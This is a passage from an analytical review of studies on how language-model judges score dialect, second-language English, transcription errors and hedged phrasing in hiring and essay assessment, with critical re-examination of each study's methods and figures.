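The hireability gap is more telling because the question asks for a decision about the person. The two versions of each introduction contained the same information, yet every model answered yes less often for the dialect version, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 19. The models may have associated informal speech with being unsuited to an office, but for most jobs that would still mean using dialect as a proxy for suitability. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 15 pairs of texts. Dialect speakers lose most when models judge professionalism, which is what an employer asks them to do by adding "professional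 tone" to a rubric.

### Rating two people side by side

Törnberg's models read the texts in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects, which may have widened the gaps. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of comparison directly. Three models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B, rated 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, first seeing each tweet alone and then both versions together.

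The models rated the standard English versions of tweets more favorably on almost every trait, even when they saw each tweet singly. The gap was largest for traits such as articulation, at 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations, and close to zero for determination. These are standard deviations of the differences within pairs, so they are not comparable with the figures for names. When the models saw both versions side by side, most of the gaps grew, and DeepSeek's increased by 52 percent on average.

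Unlike dialect, names made no difference in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, where models tied every set of applications that differed only in the name. A model can easily treat a name as irrelevant, but wording is probably harder to ignore when the prompt presents two wordings of the same thought and asks which is more articulate. A model may therefore penalize dialect more when it ranks applicants against each other than when it scores each transcript separately.

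### German dialects

German dialects also carry stereotypes, but these concern class and rural life more than race. For *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), Bui, Holtermann and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Ten models then performed two tasks.

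In the association task, a model read a passage by Writer A and one by Writer B, then assigned ten adjectives to the two writers. For the trait "uneducated", five adjectives meant educated and five meant uneducated. The score adds up how stereotypical each writer's adjectives were:

bias = share of the standard writer's adjectives that mean "educated" + share of the dialect writer's adjectives that mean "uneducated" − 1

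If the standard writer gets only the "educated" adjectives and the dialect writer only the "uneducated" ones, the score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each gets an equal mix of the two, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. If the stereotype is completely reversed, the score is −1.

In the decision task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and then made a recommendation. For example, it might send one writer to a careers-fair stall hiring psychiatrists and the other to a stall hiring farmworkers. A stereotypical choice counted as 1 and the reverse as −1, and the bias score was the average.

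OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated" in the association task and 0.91 in the decision task, where it made the stereotypical choice about 95 percent of the time. These scores are high partly because the tasks made the models divide adjectives and jobs between two people, so even a slight preference would produce a score near 1 if it affected every choice. The results therefore show a very consistent bias but not necessarily a large one. In every significant comparison between a larger and a smaller model from the same family, the larger one was more biased in its decisions about dialect text.

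Bui and colleagues also replaced the passages with descriptions such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". Naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing text written in it. In the association task, the two methods gave significantly different results in 44 of 60 comparisons, and the label produced more bias in 70 percent of cases. The decision task had 52 significant differences, and the label produced more bias in 88 percent of them.

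For African American English, the effect of a label is less consistent. Kondapally and colleagues found that labelling the dialects widened the gaps for DeepSeek and OpenAI's model in side-by-side ratings, but reduced them for DeepSeek and Llama when the models rated tweets singly. This matters because an instruction to ignore an applicant's dialect may have to mention it. Telling models to rate both dialects fairly often reduced the gaps, but the results depended on the wording and varied between runs.

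The German results suggest that race is not the only cause of dialect penalties. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two varieties spoken in Nigeria. Ten models associated Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than any other variety in the study. But when the models judged people as possible tenants, they favored Nigerian Standard English even over standard American English. In more personal settings, such as choosing a roommate, they penalized Nigerian Standard English instead. Prestige therefore seems to matter separately from race, although this evidence is limited because a language model wrote the Nigerian texts.

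### Dialect or informality?

A good paired test would change only the dialect. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, argue that the most widely used set of paired tweets changes much more. Its creators paid crowdworkers to translate tweets from African American English into standard English, and told them to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons. The workers were supposed to keep most swear words but often removed them, so in over 10 percent of pairs the original contains more swearing than the translation. Some translations are also oddly stiff because they expand every "don't" to "do not". A model that prefers the translation may be reacting to the swearing or the casual style, and the same edits might improve its judgment of a white teenager's tweets just as much.

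Hofmann and colleagues used these pairs, so the objection applies directly to their main results. But their preprint also contains the best evidence against it. They compared short phrases that differed in a single feature, such as "she be drinking" and "she's usually drinking", with no punctuation or swearing to confuse the result. All eight features evoked racial stereotypes to some degree. Habitual "be", which is distinctive of the dialect, did so about twice as strongly as "ain't" or "-in" for "-ing", which are common in casual English generally. Informality alone would not obviously explain that difference.

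The researchers also added random errors to standard English, and this evoked weaker stereotypes than real dialect did. The stereotypes are therefore unlikely to be a general response to mistakes, but they could still be a response to casual style, because random errors don't make English casual. Both checks used only GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which are much older and weaker than any model an employer would use now.

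Hofmann and colleagues also used a second set of tweets, in which the standard English texts were ordinary tweets instead of translations. Harvey and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison because the two groups of tweets should be about equally informal. The gap in conviction rates was 2.7 points, compared with 8.5 for the translated pairs, but the gap in death sentences was 8.5 points, compared with 3.0. These tweets also differ in subject matter, so the changes can't be attributed to formality alone. The results still show that the prejudice isn't just a product of the translations, although its measured size depends heavily on the texts.

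Kondapally and colleagues used the translated pairs without any such checks, and swearing would obviously affect some of the traits they tested, such as rudeness. Their finding about side-by-side ratings is more secure, because the tweets were the same in both formats, but the comparison may have amplified a reaction to informality as well as to dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* took its African American English sentences from the same collection, so that part of its results has the same weakness.

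Törnberg's texts avoid most of these problems because they don't come from the tweet collection. Still, several of the nine features are also common in other casual speech, including "ain't", "gon'" and "real" meaning "very". Törnberg's published code records which features each text contains, so another researcher could repeat the test with only the distinctive features. The gap might also be smaller in real interviews, because speech recognisers often write "working" when an applicant says "workin'", and many people use less dialect in an interview than with friends. Hofmann and colleagues found weaker stereotypes when a text contained fewer dialect features.

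The objection applies least to the German study, because an encyclopaedia article is fairly formal in any dialect. The vocabulary does differ, as it would between any two dialects this far apart. Bui and colleagues also tested standard German with about half of its words randomly altered, and found more bias against real dialect than against the altered text on every trait except friendliness.

Harvey and colleagues suggest changing dialect and tidiness separately. To audit Amazon's shopping chatbot, they used software that inserts documented dialect features by rule, then made further versions without capitals, without punctuation and with typos. None of the studies of character or hireability used this design. But inserted features may understate the effect of natural dialect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* cites a study in which inserted features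 reduced models' performance on reasoning tests considerably less than human-written dialect did.

### Why dialect gaps persist

If training overcorrected name bias, as Törnberg suggests, it may have left dialect bias largely untouched because dialect bias is harder to detect. That would explain why dialect gaps persist. Hofmann and colleagues make a similar argument about training on human feedback, in which developers adjust a model to produce the answers that human raters prefer. They argue that raters notice open racism but not prejudice against a dialect.

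Their best evidence is a comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been through this training. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the group. When the prompt used only dialect, it barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. This is what the explanation predicts, but it is one pair of old models, which may have differed in other ways. The results of *Aligning to What?* (2025) fit the explanation less well, because every model in that study had unfavourable associations with African Americans even when the prompt named them.

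*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found a related pattern in two small models, which refused more requests when users said they were Black but almost none when the requests were in African American English. Safety training had evidently made the models sensitive to the stated identity but not to the dialect. But refusing a request is very different from judging an applicant, so this is only indirect support.

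Training may also make dialect bias worse. Haq and Saldías cite research finding that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often score standard English higher than African American English. A simpler possibility is that dialect is a stronger signal than a name. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 often failed to infer race from a name. Dialect can affect every sentence, and a model can mark down the grammar without inferring race. The German results fit this explanation well.

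Comparing the same model before and after further training could separate these explanations if the test varied both names and dialect. If Törnberg is right, both gaps should be negative before the training, and only the name gap should shrink or reverse after it. If the name gap is small from the start, names are probably a weaker signal. If the dialect gap grows, the training contributes to it. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* included models with and without instruction training and found negative associations with African American English in all of them, but it didn't test names.

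Developers could also train against dialect bias directly. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give each dialect tweet the same score it had given the tweet's standard version. The gaps shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. This is weak evidence, from a single attempt with a small model, that dialect bias has not survived only because nobody trained against it.

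## Second-language and national varieties of English

Second-language English and national varieties such as Indian English also show in a transcript, through features such as missing articles and unfamiliar phrasing. Paired tests of these features are rare. Most studies compare different people, so they have to separate bias in the judge model from real differences in what people said or how well they wrote.

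### Interviews from the UK and India

For *Invisible Filters*, Rao and colleagues recruited 200 job seekers to record video interviews. The 100 Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' university, and all reported professional fluency in English. The other 100 came from Prolific, an online panel of paid research participants. They lived in the UK or Ireland and spoke English as their first language.

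Each person had up to five minutes to answer each of five questions. The first was an opener such as "Tell me about yourself", and the software drew the others at random from a pool covering topics such as work experience, leadership and career goals. The questions were not for a particular job. Whisper transcribed the answers, and the researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both since superseded, then acted as a recruiter and rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on hireability, positive impression, self-promotion and storytelling. The prompt instructed them not to speculate about the candidate's background.

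Technical problems reduced the sample to 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian group and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK group. One can use the published test statistics to calculate the chance that a randomly chosen UK transcript outscores a randomly chosen Indian one, counting a tie as half a win. This chance would be 50 percent if there were no gap between the groups.

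| Quality | UK ahead, GPT-4o | UK ahead, Gemini | UK lead after language controls (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 76% | 80% | 0.44 |
| Positive impression | 77% | 80% | 0.49 |
| Self-promotion | 61% | 53% | 0.28 |
| Storytelling | 79% | 75% | 0.83 |

Only Gemini's gap in self-promotion was not statistically significant. The last column comes from a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The other factors were variety of vocabulary, sentence length, reading ease, and the frequency of hedging and assertive words. The UK lead remained for all four qualities when these factors were held constant.

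Rao and colleagues suggest that the models penalised long sentences, which they say are common in Indian academic English. Their own figures don't support this. They measured reading ease with the Flesch formula, which already includes sentence length:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × words per sentence − 84.6 × syllables per word

In the regression for hireability, each extra word per sentence lowers the score by 0.014 points, and each extra point of reading ease lowers it by 0.016. But adding one word to the average sentence also reduces reading ease by 1.015 points, which raises the score by about 0.016. The two effects cancel almost exactly, and the same is true for the other three qualities. Longer words still raise the score, but sentence length can't explain why the Indian transcripts scored lower.

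### Other explanations for the gap

The two groups differed in age as well as in their English. Half of the UK participants were 30 or older, and probably had more work experience to talk about than students of 18 to 23. That experience would help most with storytelling, defined in the study as describing a past situation, the task, the actions taken and the results, and this is where the gap was largest. Because 64 of the UK participants were also students, the researchers could have compared young students in both countries, but they report no such comparison.

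The controls also left out answer length. Variety of vocabulary is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, which falls as a text gets longer because people repeat common words. Transcripts with less varied vocabulary scored higher on self-promotion and storytelling, but this may only be because the models scored longer answers higher.

The study had no human ratings to compare with the models' scores. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect real differences in performance, but still find it concerning because both groups were "randomly selected job seekers". However, one group came from a single university and the other from a paid panel, so neither is a random sample of a country's job seekers. The study is good evidence that these two models rated the groups differently, but weak evidence about the cause. A paired test, with each Indian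 transcript rewritten in British English, would be more convincing.

In a paired test of names, GPT-4o scored 50 of the Indian transcripts under each of eight identities, which combined male or female, North or South Indian, and upper or lower caste. Region and caste had no significant effect. Gender had a small effect on two of the qualities, but this disappeared in follow-up comparisons.

This null result is much weaker evidence than the one from Vohra and Ravikiran's 40,726 requests. If random variation in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, comparing 200 scorings with another 200 gives a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/200) = 0.05 points. The test would then usually miss a gap like the 0.047 points that Vohra and Ravikiran found for Black names. The test also used only one model. Every name was Indian, so it can't show whether a British name would have raised the scores.

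### Answers without articles

*I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* includes a paired test of one feature of second-language grammar. Many speakers of Korean and Slavic languages leave out "a" and "the" in English because their first languages have no articles. Kharchenko and colleagues had seven models score scripted interview answers with and without articles, so that "I break the problem into parts" would become "I break problem into parts". They call the omission an accent marker, although it involves grammar, not pronunciation.

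The evidence for a difference was strongest for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, where chance alone would produce a result this extreme about once in a quadrillion times. It was also very strong for Llama 3.1 8B, Command R+ and Gemma 2 2B. Microsoft's Phi-4 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054), and two small models, OLMoE and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, were far from it. By contrast, all seven models gave lower scores to hedged answers in the same paper's main experiment.

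The paper reports only these p-values for the article test. A p-value depends on the size of a difference, how consistent it is and how much data there is, so a tiny penalty applied to every answer could produce a very low one. The paper describes the differences as bias against accented answers but doesn't give the scores or say which version scored higher. It also treats the three non-significant results as evidence that those models were unbiased, but they could equally mean that the models scored too erratically for a penalty to show up, which is quite likely for models this small.

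### First language and essay scores

Unlike the UK and Indian interviews, essays from language tests have scores from trained human raters. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English for university applicants, with 1,100 essays for each of the writers' 11 first languages. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B, which Gayed had trained further on 480 other TOEFL essays, scored them from 0 to 5 in half-point steps.

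The public version of the data gives the raters' score for each essay only as a band: low (1 to 2), medium (2.5 to 3.5) or high (4 to 5). Gayed therefore compared the model's scores for essays in the same band. In every band, the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish than to those whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. It kept 86 percent of the high-band essays by German speakers in the high band, but only 52 percent of those by Japanese speakers. It moved the rest down to medium.

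Hindi speakers scored well above the average for their band, almost level with French speakers, while Arabic speakers scored about as far below average as Chinese speakers, so the divide was not simply between Europe and everywhere else. The mix of essays in the model's extra training did not explain the pattern either, since Korean and Spanish writers contributed similar numbers of essays but scored on opposite sides of the average.

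A more serious alternative is that essays in the same band differed in quality between the two groups. A high-band essay can deserve anything from 4 to 5, so if European writers were usually near the top of the band and East Asian writers near the bottom, a fair judge would also find a gap. Some difference of this kind is likely, because 43 percent of the European essays were in the high band, compared with 22 percent of the East Asian ones.

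The share of essays in each band gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. If the true scores in each group follow a bell curve, a fair judge would find the following gaps:

| Band | European lead in the model's scores | Lead expected from a fair judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.15 |

On this estimate, real differences within the bands would explain about half of the gap in the high band but almost none of it in the low band. The estimate assumes the human raters put every essay in the right band. If they made mistakes, the expected gaps would be somewhat larger, because a European essay in the medium band is more likely than an East Asian one to be a strong essay that the raters underrated. Even so, the model probably responded to features of the writing that are associated with the writer's first language and that the raters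 weighed differently. The raters' exact scores would settle whether it did.

Evidence from other models is mixed. Gayed cites a study by Liu, Qi and Lu in which a version of GPT-3.5, trained on essays from the same collection, also overrated German writers more than the other three groups tested. But Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) report in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* that an earlier study of GPT-4 and short essays found no significant variation in bias by first language.

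Developers who train their own scoring models may be able to reduce such gaps. *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (Fan and Yun, 2026) found that two older kinds of scoring model gave the most proficient second-language writers lower marks than they deserved. Further training on matched pairs of essays by first- and second-language writers cut this bias by 40 percent and made the scores more accurate overall. An employer that only prompts a commercial model can't retrain it in this way.

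### Whether a model recognises a second-language writer

A judge could mark down second-language writing because it reacts to each unusual phrase, or because it identifies the writer as non-native and judges the whole essay differently. Yang and colleagues looked for signs of the second in 5,592 essays by American school students, 561 of whom were not native speakers of English. GPT-4o guessed whether each writer was a native speaker and, in separate sessions, scored the essays using a rubric and three examples.

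GPT-4o almost always offered a guess about whether the writer was a native speaker, and its guesses were right 82 percent of the time on average across six essay topics. Always answering "native" would have been right 92 percent of the time, because so few writers were non-native. The essays on distance learning are a better test, because a quarter of their writers were non-native. GPT-4o was right about 86 percent of those essays, compared with 75 percent for always answering "native", so it evidently recognised some second-language writers from their essays alone.

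When GPT-4o guessed the writer's background correctly, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.21 points more for non-native writers than for native ones, on a six-point scale. When it guessed wrongly or said it was uncertain, its errors were slightly smaller for non-native writers. The pattern varied across the six topics. It was significant in three, reversed in one and unclear in two, and five of the topics had only 26 to 60 non-native writers each.

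The paper doesn't establish that GPT-4o marked these students too harshly, because larger errors could include marks that were too high. It also can't show that recognising the writers as non-native caused the errors. GPT-4o guessed whether the writers were native speakers in a separate session, so its guesses were not available when it scored the essays. The essays it identified as non-native probably contained more second-language features, which could have affected the scores directly. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could give the model the same essay twice, once labelled as a native speaker's and once as a non-native speaker's.

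### When the human scores are biased

Both essay studies treat the human score as the standard. That works only if the human raters were fair. Suppose that each score is the true quality of the essay plus whatever the scorer's bias adds or takes away. Subtracting one from the other removes the quality:

judge's score − human score = judge's bias − human bias

The comparison therefore measures how much more biased the judge is than the raters. If both take 0.5 points off second-language writers' scores, the difference is zero and the judge looks fair. If the raters take off 0.5 points and the judge takes off only 0.2, the judge appears to favour second-language writers by 0.3 points, even though it penalises them.

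This is a legitimate concern in hiring. *Lost in Transcription* cites research in which people with non-standard accents got lower evaluations at work even when they performed equally well. Essay raters can't hear an accent, but they can recognise second-language grammar, as GPT-4o did.

The standard also has to match what is being assessed. TOEFL raters are right to take grammar into account, but a model that scored problem-solving in a job interview the same way would be using grammar as a proxy.

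### Transcription errors that look like incoherence

In a spoken interview, some of the odd English in a transcript comes from the speech recogniser. Modern recognisers contain a language model that helps them choose likely words when the sound is unclear, so with an unfamiliar accent they may write something fluent that the applicant never said. The judge model receives only the transcript, usually without any indication of which words were uncertain. If a recognition error makes an answer suddenly change subject, it looks like disorganised thinking, and the judge may take marks off for coherence or relevance.

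*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* recently measured how often this happens. In 511 recordings of Indian-accented speech, the largest version of Whisper inserted 9.6 extra words for every 100 spoken, compared with about one per 100 for US accents. Over 40 percent of the insertions were loops in which Whisper repeated itself. For example, it turned a sentence about an officer named Boyd into "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". In about a tenth of cases, it made up content. One speaker's advice to "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens", which is good English and would give a judge no reason to suspect a transcription error.

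A newer or larger speech recogniser is not always more accurate. For Indian accents, the medium-sized version of Whisper got 13.2 percent of words wrong, compared with 19.0 percent for the largest version. At the higher rate, a 200-word answer would contain about 38 errors, compared with 15 for a US speaker. The speakers were reading sentences aloud, and interview speech is usually harder to transcribe.

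Other recognisers are nearly as accurate for Indian accents as for US ones in good conditions. In *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had error rates of 7.2 percent for Indian accents, 6.7 percent for US accents and 8.8 percent for UK accents in quiet audio. With background noise, the rates rose to 43, 27 and 34 percent, although these figures are much less certain. Taking an interview in a noisy room may therefore disadvantage an applicant with an Indian accent more than an American.

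Hesitation also causes transcription errors. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites findings that second-language learners use fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers, and that Whisper correctly transcribes only 56 percent of disfluent words, which include these fillers. Leaving out an "um" helps the applicant, but if the recogniser writes a real word instead, the sentence may stop making sense. Some recognisers also add small words such as "the", which may hide the missing articles that several models reacted to in the test of scripted answers.

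It is less clear how much these errors change a judge's scores. In *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children* (2025), a language model scored children's spoken stories almost as accurately from error-filled machine transcripts as from human ones. However, translating the transcripts into English improved the scores, possibly because the translation software repaired some of the errors. Hickman and colleagues found that transcription errors caused no meaningful bias in interview scores, but their models were trained on similar errors. Neither result rules out a penalty when a general-purpose judge reads English transcripts that contain far more errors for one accent than for another.

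This uncertainty also affects the comparison of UK and Indian interviews, which were transcribed with a small version of Whisper. Rao and colleagues checked 30 percent of the transcripts by hand and found that most errors were in names, which they then replaced with placeholders. They acknowledge that subtler errors may remain, particularly in the Indian transcripts. Correcting all the transcripts by hand and scoring them again would show how much of the gap came from transcription errors.

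## Confident and hedged phrasing

Hedging, unlike leaving out "a" or "the", might be evidence of how well someone can program. People soften claims with "I think" or "sort of" out of politeness and habit, but also when they don't know the answer. A judge model that scores hedged answers lower could therefore be reacting to style or detecting weak knowledge. The main experiment on hedging in interviews found a large penalty, but it only partly separates these two explanations.

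### The same questions, answered two ways

For *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko and colleagues collected 100 common questions for software engineering interviews, in ten categories such as problem solving, initiative and attention to detail. Each question had a hedged answer and a confident one. According to the methods section, GPT-4o produced both versions from a single good answer and the researchers checked them by hand, although another passage describes both as human-generated.

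In each simulated interview, a judge model scored the hedged and confident answers to the same ten randomly chosen questions. It read one answer at a time, along with the question, its category and a rubric with levels from 1 to 5. It then read its own ratings and explanations and decided whether the candidate should advance, advance with reservations or not advance. The researchers ran 20 interviews per condition on each of seven models, all small or old by today's standards.

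Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged answers 2.610, a gap of 0.666 points. All seven models scored the hedged answers lower, in every category of question. The gap ranged from about 0.4 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 1.3 points for Llama 3.3 70B. Candidates who hedged also got worse final decisions.

The paper's abstract describes hedged answers as scoring 25.6 percent lower, which overstates the result:

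0.666 / 3.276 = 20.3 percent

0.666 / 2.610 = 25.5 percent

Hedged answers scored about 20 percent lower than confident ones. The published figure is close to the percentage by which confident answers scored higher than hedged ones. Neither percentage means much on a scale that starts at 1, so the gap in points is the better measure.

Two tables give different gaps for Microsoft's Phi-4. One lists 1.03 points, with a confident score of 3.89, and the other lists 0.53. The overall average of 3.276 requires a confident score of 3.39, so 3.89 is probably a misprint and 0.53 the correct gap.

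A difference of two-thirds of a point can decide an application, because the researchers' software used an average of 3.0 as its threshold for advancing a candidate. The average score for hedged phrasing was below 3.0 for all seven models, while the average for confident phrasing was above 3.0 for six of them.

### Whether the pairs match in content

The experiment can show that hedging caused the gap only if the two answers in each pair have the same content. The paper prints three sample pairs, and the answers in each differ in more than tone.

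One question asks how the candidate balances several projects. The confident candidate uses "task management tools", sets clear priorities and allocates time efficiently. The hedging candidate tries to prioritise by urgency and impact and keeps track of deadlines, but doesn't mention any tools. The rubric gives a 2 for "few good examples", a 3 for "some" and a 4 for "many", so a judge that followed it could score the confident answer higher without reacting to tone.

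Another question is about the candidate's greatest strength. Both answers name problem-solving and mention breaking problems down. But the hedged one calls it "one of my strengths", which doesn't quite answer the question, and only the confident one mentions applying algorithms. In the last pair, which is about Big-O notation, the hedged answer is more accurate. Programmers use this notation to describe how an algorithm's running time or memory use grows with the size of its input. The hedged answer says that it "mainly" concerns the worst case, while the confident answer leaves out the qualification, even though programmers use the notation for average cases too.

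Three pairs can't show how common such differences are among the other 97, but the researchers chose these three as illustrations, so they are unlikely to be the worst. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from models rewarding more specific content, and the paper gives no way to tell how much. The agreement among all seven models doesn't settle this, because they all read the same pairs. A stricter test would insert "I think" or "probably" into an answer and change nothing else.

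### How the models explained low scores

Kharchenko and colleagues also read six models' explanations for their final decisions on 11 hedged and 11 confident interviews each. They excluded DeepSeek because its output broke off too early. The most common complaint was a lack of detail, which appeared in the explanations for 60 of the 66 hedged interviews (about 90 percent) and 53 of the 66 confident ones (80 percent). The researchers conclude that both kinds of interview were about equally detailed, so the difference in scores must come from style.

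That doesn't follow, because they recorded only whether the complaint appeared at least once in the assessment of a whole interview, and almost any interview of ten very short answers would prompt it. This measure can't detect a moderate difference in detail. The seven-interview difference is also weak evidence, since chance would produce one at least that large about one time in twelve. The complaint was often fair, too. Llama 3.1 8B gave a 1 to a candidate who said they try to take feedback constructively and see it as a chance to grow. That score is harsh, but the answer doesn't contain an example.

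The comments on technical knowledge are more worrying. Llama 3.3 70B credited the candidate with at least basic technical competence in seven of the 11 confident interviews but only two of the hedged ones. It praised the clarity of eight confident interviews and no hedged ones. Hedging seems to have affected the model's assessment of knowledge as well as communication, which would be a halo effect. If so, an employer who didn't care about communication couldn't remove the effect by ignoring the communication score. However, the model wrote these comments after reading its own earlier ratings, so lower ratings alone could have produced a harsher summary, and a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones.

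### Real interviews and newer models

The real interviews from Britain and India show no such penalty. In the regressions for *Invisible Filters*, candidates who used more hedging words got very slightly higher scores on all four qualities, but none of these effects was statistically significant. Assertive words such as "clearly" and "certainly" had a somewhat larger positive effect, but it fell just short of significance for each quality.

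This doesn't refute the scripted experiment, because the regression compares different people. Thoughtful candidates may both hedge more and give better answers, which would hide a penalty for hedging. But the scripted answers contain far more hedging than normal speech. The three hedged samples have one hedge each and total 50 words, a rate of about 60 per 1,000, compared with 20 to 22 per 1,000 in a study of real job interviews that Kharchenko and colleagues cite. A judge might ignore an occasional "maybe" in a five-minute answer but react to one in every sentence.

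*Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on 2026 models. It used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in both a more confident and a more cautious style. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed each version separately. They consistently and strongly preferred the confident versions. Rewriting the papers to resemble native or non-native academic English had a much smaller effect, which varied between models. The preference for confidence has therefore persisted as models have improved.

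The preference for confident phrasing may be mostly a penalty for heavy hedging, though. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones, so the cautious versions were much further from the originals.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues checked content more carefully than the researchers in the interview experiment did. The confident versions scored 0.965 out of 1 on an automatic measure of factual consistency with the original, and the cautious ones scored 0.895. The cautious score rose to 0.935 when hedges and emphatic words were removed before comparing, which still leaves a small difference. In science, a hedge can also change the claim. In the paper's example, a method "preserving" the content of a text becomes one "seeking to preserve" it, and a reviewer who reads that literally has some reason to be less impressed.

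Studies of how models judge other models' answers suggest the same. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges on answers containing phrases that state how sure the writer is. All the judges, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for such phrases, especially those expressing doubt. This suggests the judges scored a plain statement higher than one that begins "I am certain that", so a candidate may gain little from adding emphatic words.

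*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes assertiveness among the 12 biases in its benchmark. Its example of an answer that might win through confidence alone is "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9". The researchers start with pairs of answers that people have ranked, then add the irrelevant feature. They count only the comparisons that the judge got right beforehand, so a changed verdict can't simply mean that the judge was unable to identify the better answer. They found substantial biases in both prompted judges and trained scoring models, with large differences between models.

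Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, offer a possible reason for such differences. They asked 21 models to compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate attributes. When two models preferred different answers overall, they still agreed 85.9 percent of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. So models probably agree on which candidate sounds more certain but give that certainty different weight. If so, an employer that changes its judge model can't assume the penalty for hedging will stay the same.

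### Calibration, weak knowledge and habit

Whether a judge should react to a hedge depends on why the speaker used it. One good reason is calibration, which means sounding sure when you are likely to be right and unsure when you are not. Suppose two applicants each answer ten technical questions and get seven right. One states all ten answers flatly. The other states six flatly, all correct, and hedges four, of which one is correct. Both know the same amount, but the second applicant's colleagues will know which answers to check. A judge that took 0.67 points off every hedged answer would score the second applicant 0.27 points lower on average, even though that applicant is safer to work with.

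Some questions have no certain answer. In the interview experiment, a candidate who was asked about the next five years said they "hope to grow". DeepSeek gave the candidate a 2 and called the answer vague. It may well have been vague, but "hope" is the right word for a plan that depends on other people.

A hedge is sometimes evidence of weak knowledge. A candidate who thinks they "saw something about a recent expansion" at the company probably knows less about it than one who states it as a fact. Someone who says they are "fairly comfortable" with Python may be describing their actual level. If the score is meant to measure knowledge or skill, a judge is right to consider these hedges.

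Hedging is only a proxy for uncertainty because people also hedge out of habit. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews research showing that people hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and when a subject has serious consequences. A job interview meets all these conditions, so many applicants will hedge about things they know perfectly well. Norms also differ between languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 59 percent of the expressions of certainty GPT-4o wrote in Japanese softened the claim, which fits documented Japanese usage, while forceful expressions were more common in German and Mandarin. Applicants may well carry such norms into English.

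For some jobs, hedging is part of the trait an employer wants to measure. The rubric in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) measures how open a speaker seems to other views, and awards up to four points for hedges such as "I think" and "it depends", but none for empty filler. An employer might want this kind of hedging from a mediator but more confident phrasing from an auctioneer.

A single "I think" rarely shows whether a speaker is unsure or hedging out of habit, but the pattern over a whole interview can help. Habitual hedgers soften everything, even facts they know, such as their own job title. Calibrated speakers hedge only some claims and can usually explain why they are unsure when asked.

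A better experiment would vary both the correctness of an answer and its tone. If a judge treats hedges as evidence of what the speaker knows, hedging should lower the score of a correct answer but raise the score of a wrong one, because being unsure is better than being confidently wrong. If the judge just rewards assertive wording, hedging should lower both scores. The interview experiment used only good answers, so it couldn't distinguish between these two explanations.

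### How much more women hedge

Kharchenko and colleagues present hedging mainly as a marker of gender, and warn that penalising it discriminates against women. The interview study they cite did find a gender difference, but a small one. Women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3, or about 44 and 41 in a 2,000-word interview.

*Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) combined 29 studies with 3,502 participants. Women scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than men on tentative language, which included hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?") and intensifiers ("so hard"). The difference was 0.15 for hedges alone, and 0.09 for all tentative language in studies outside laboratories. At 0.2 standard deviations, the distributions for men and women overlap by about 85 percent. Leaper and Robnett interpret the difference more as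 a sign of sensitivity to other people than as a lack of assertiveness.

A rough calculation shows what this would mean for scores. If about 60 extra hedges per 1,000 words cost 0.666 points, and the penalty grows in proportion, then women's 1.8 extra hedges would cost them

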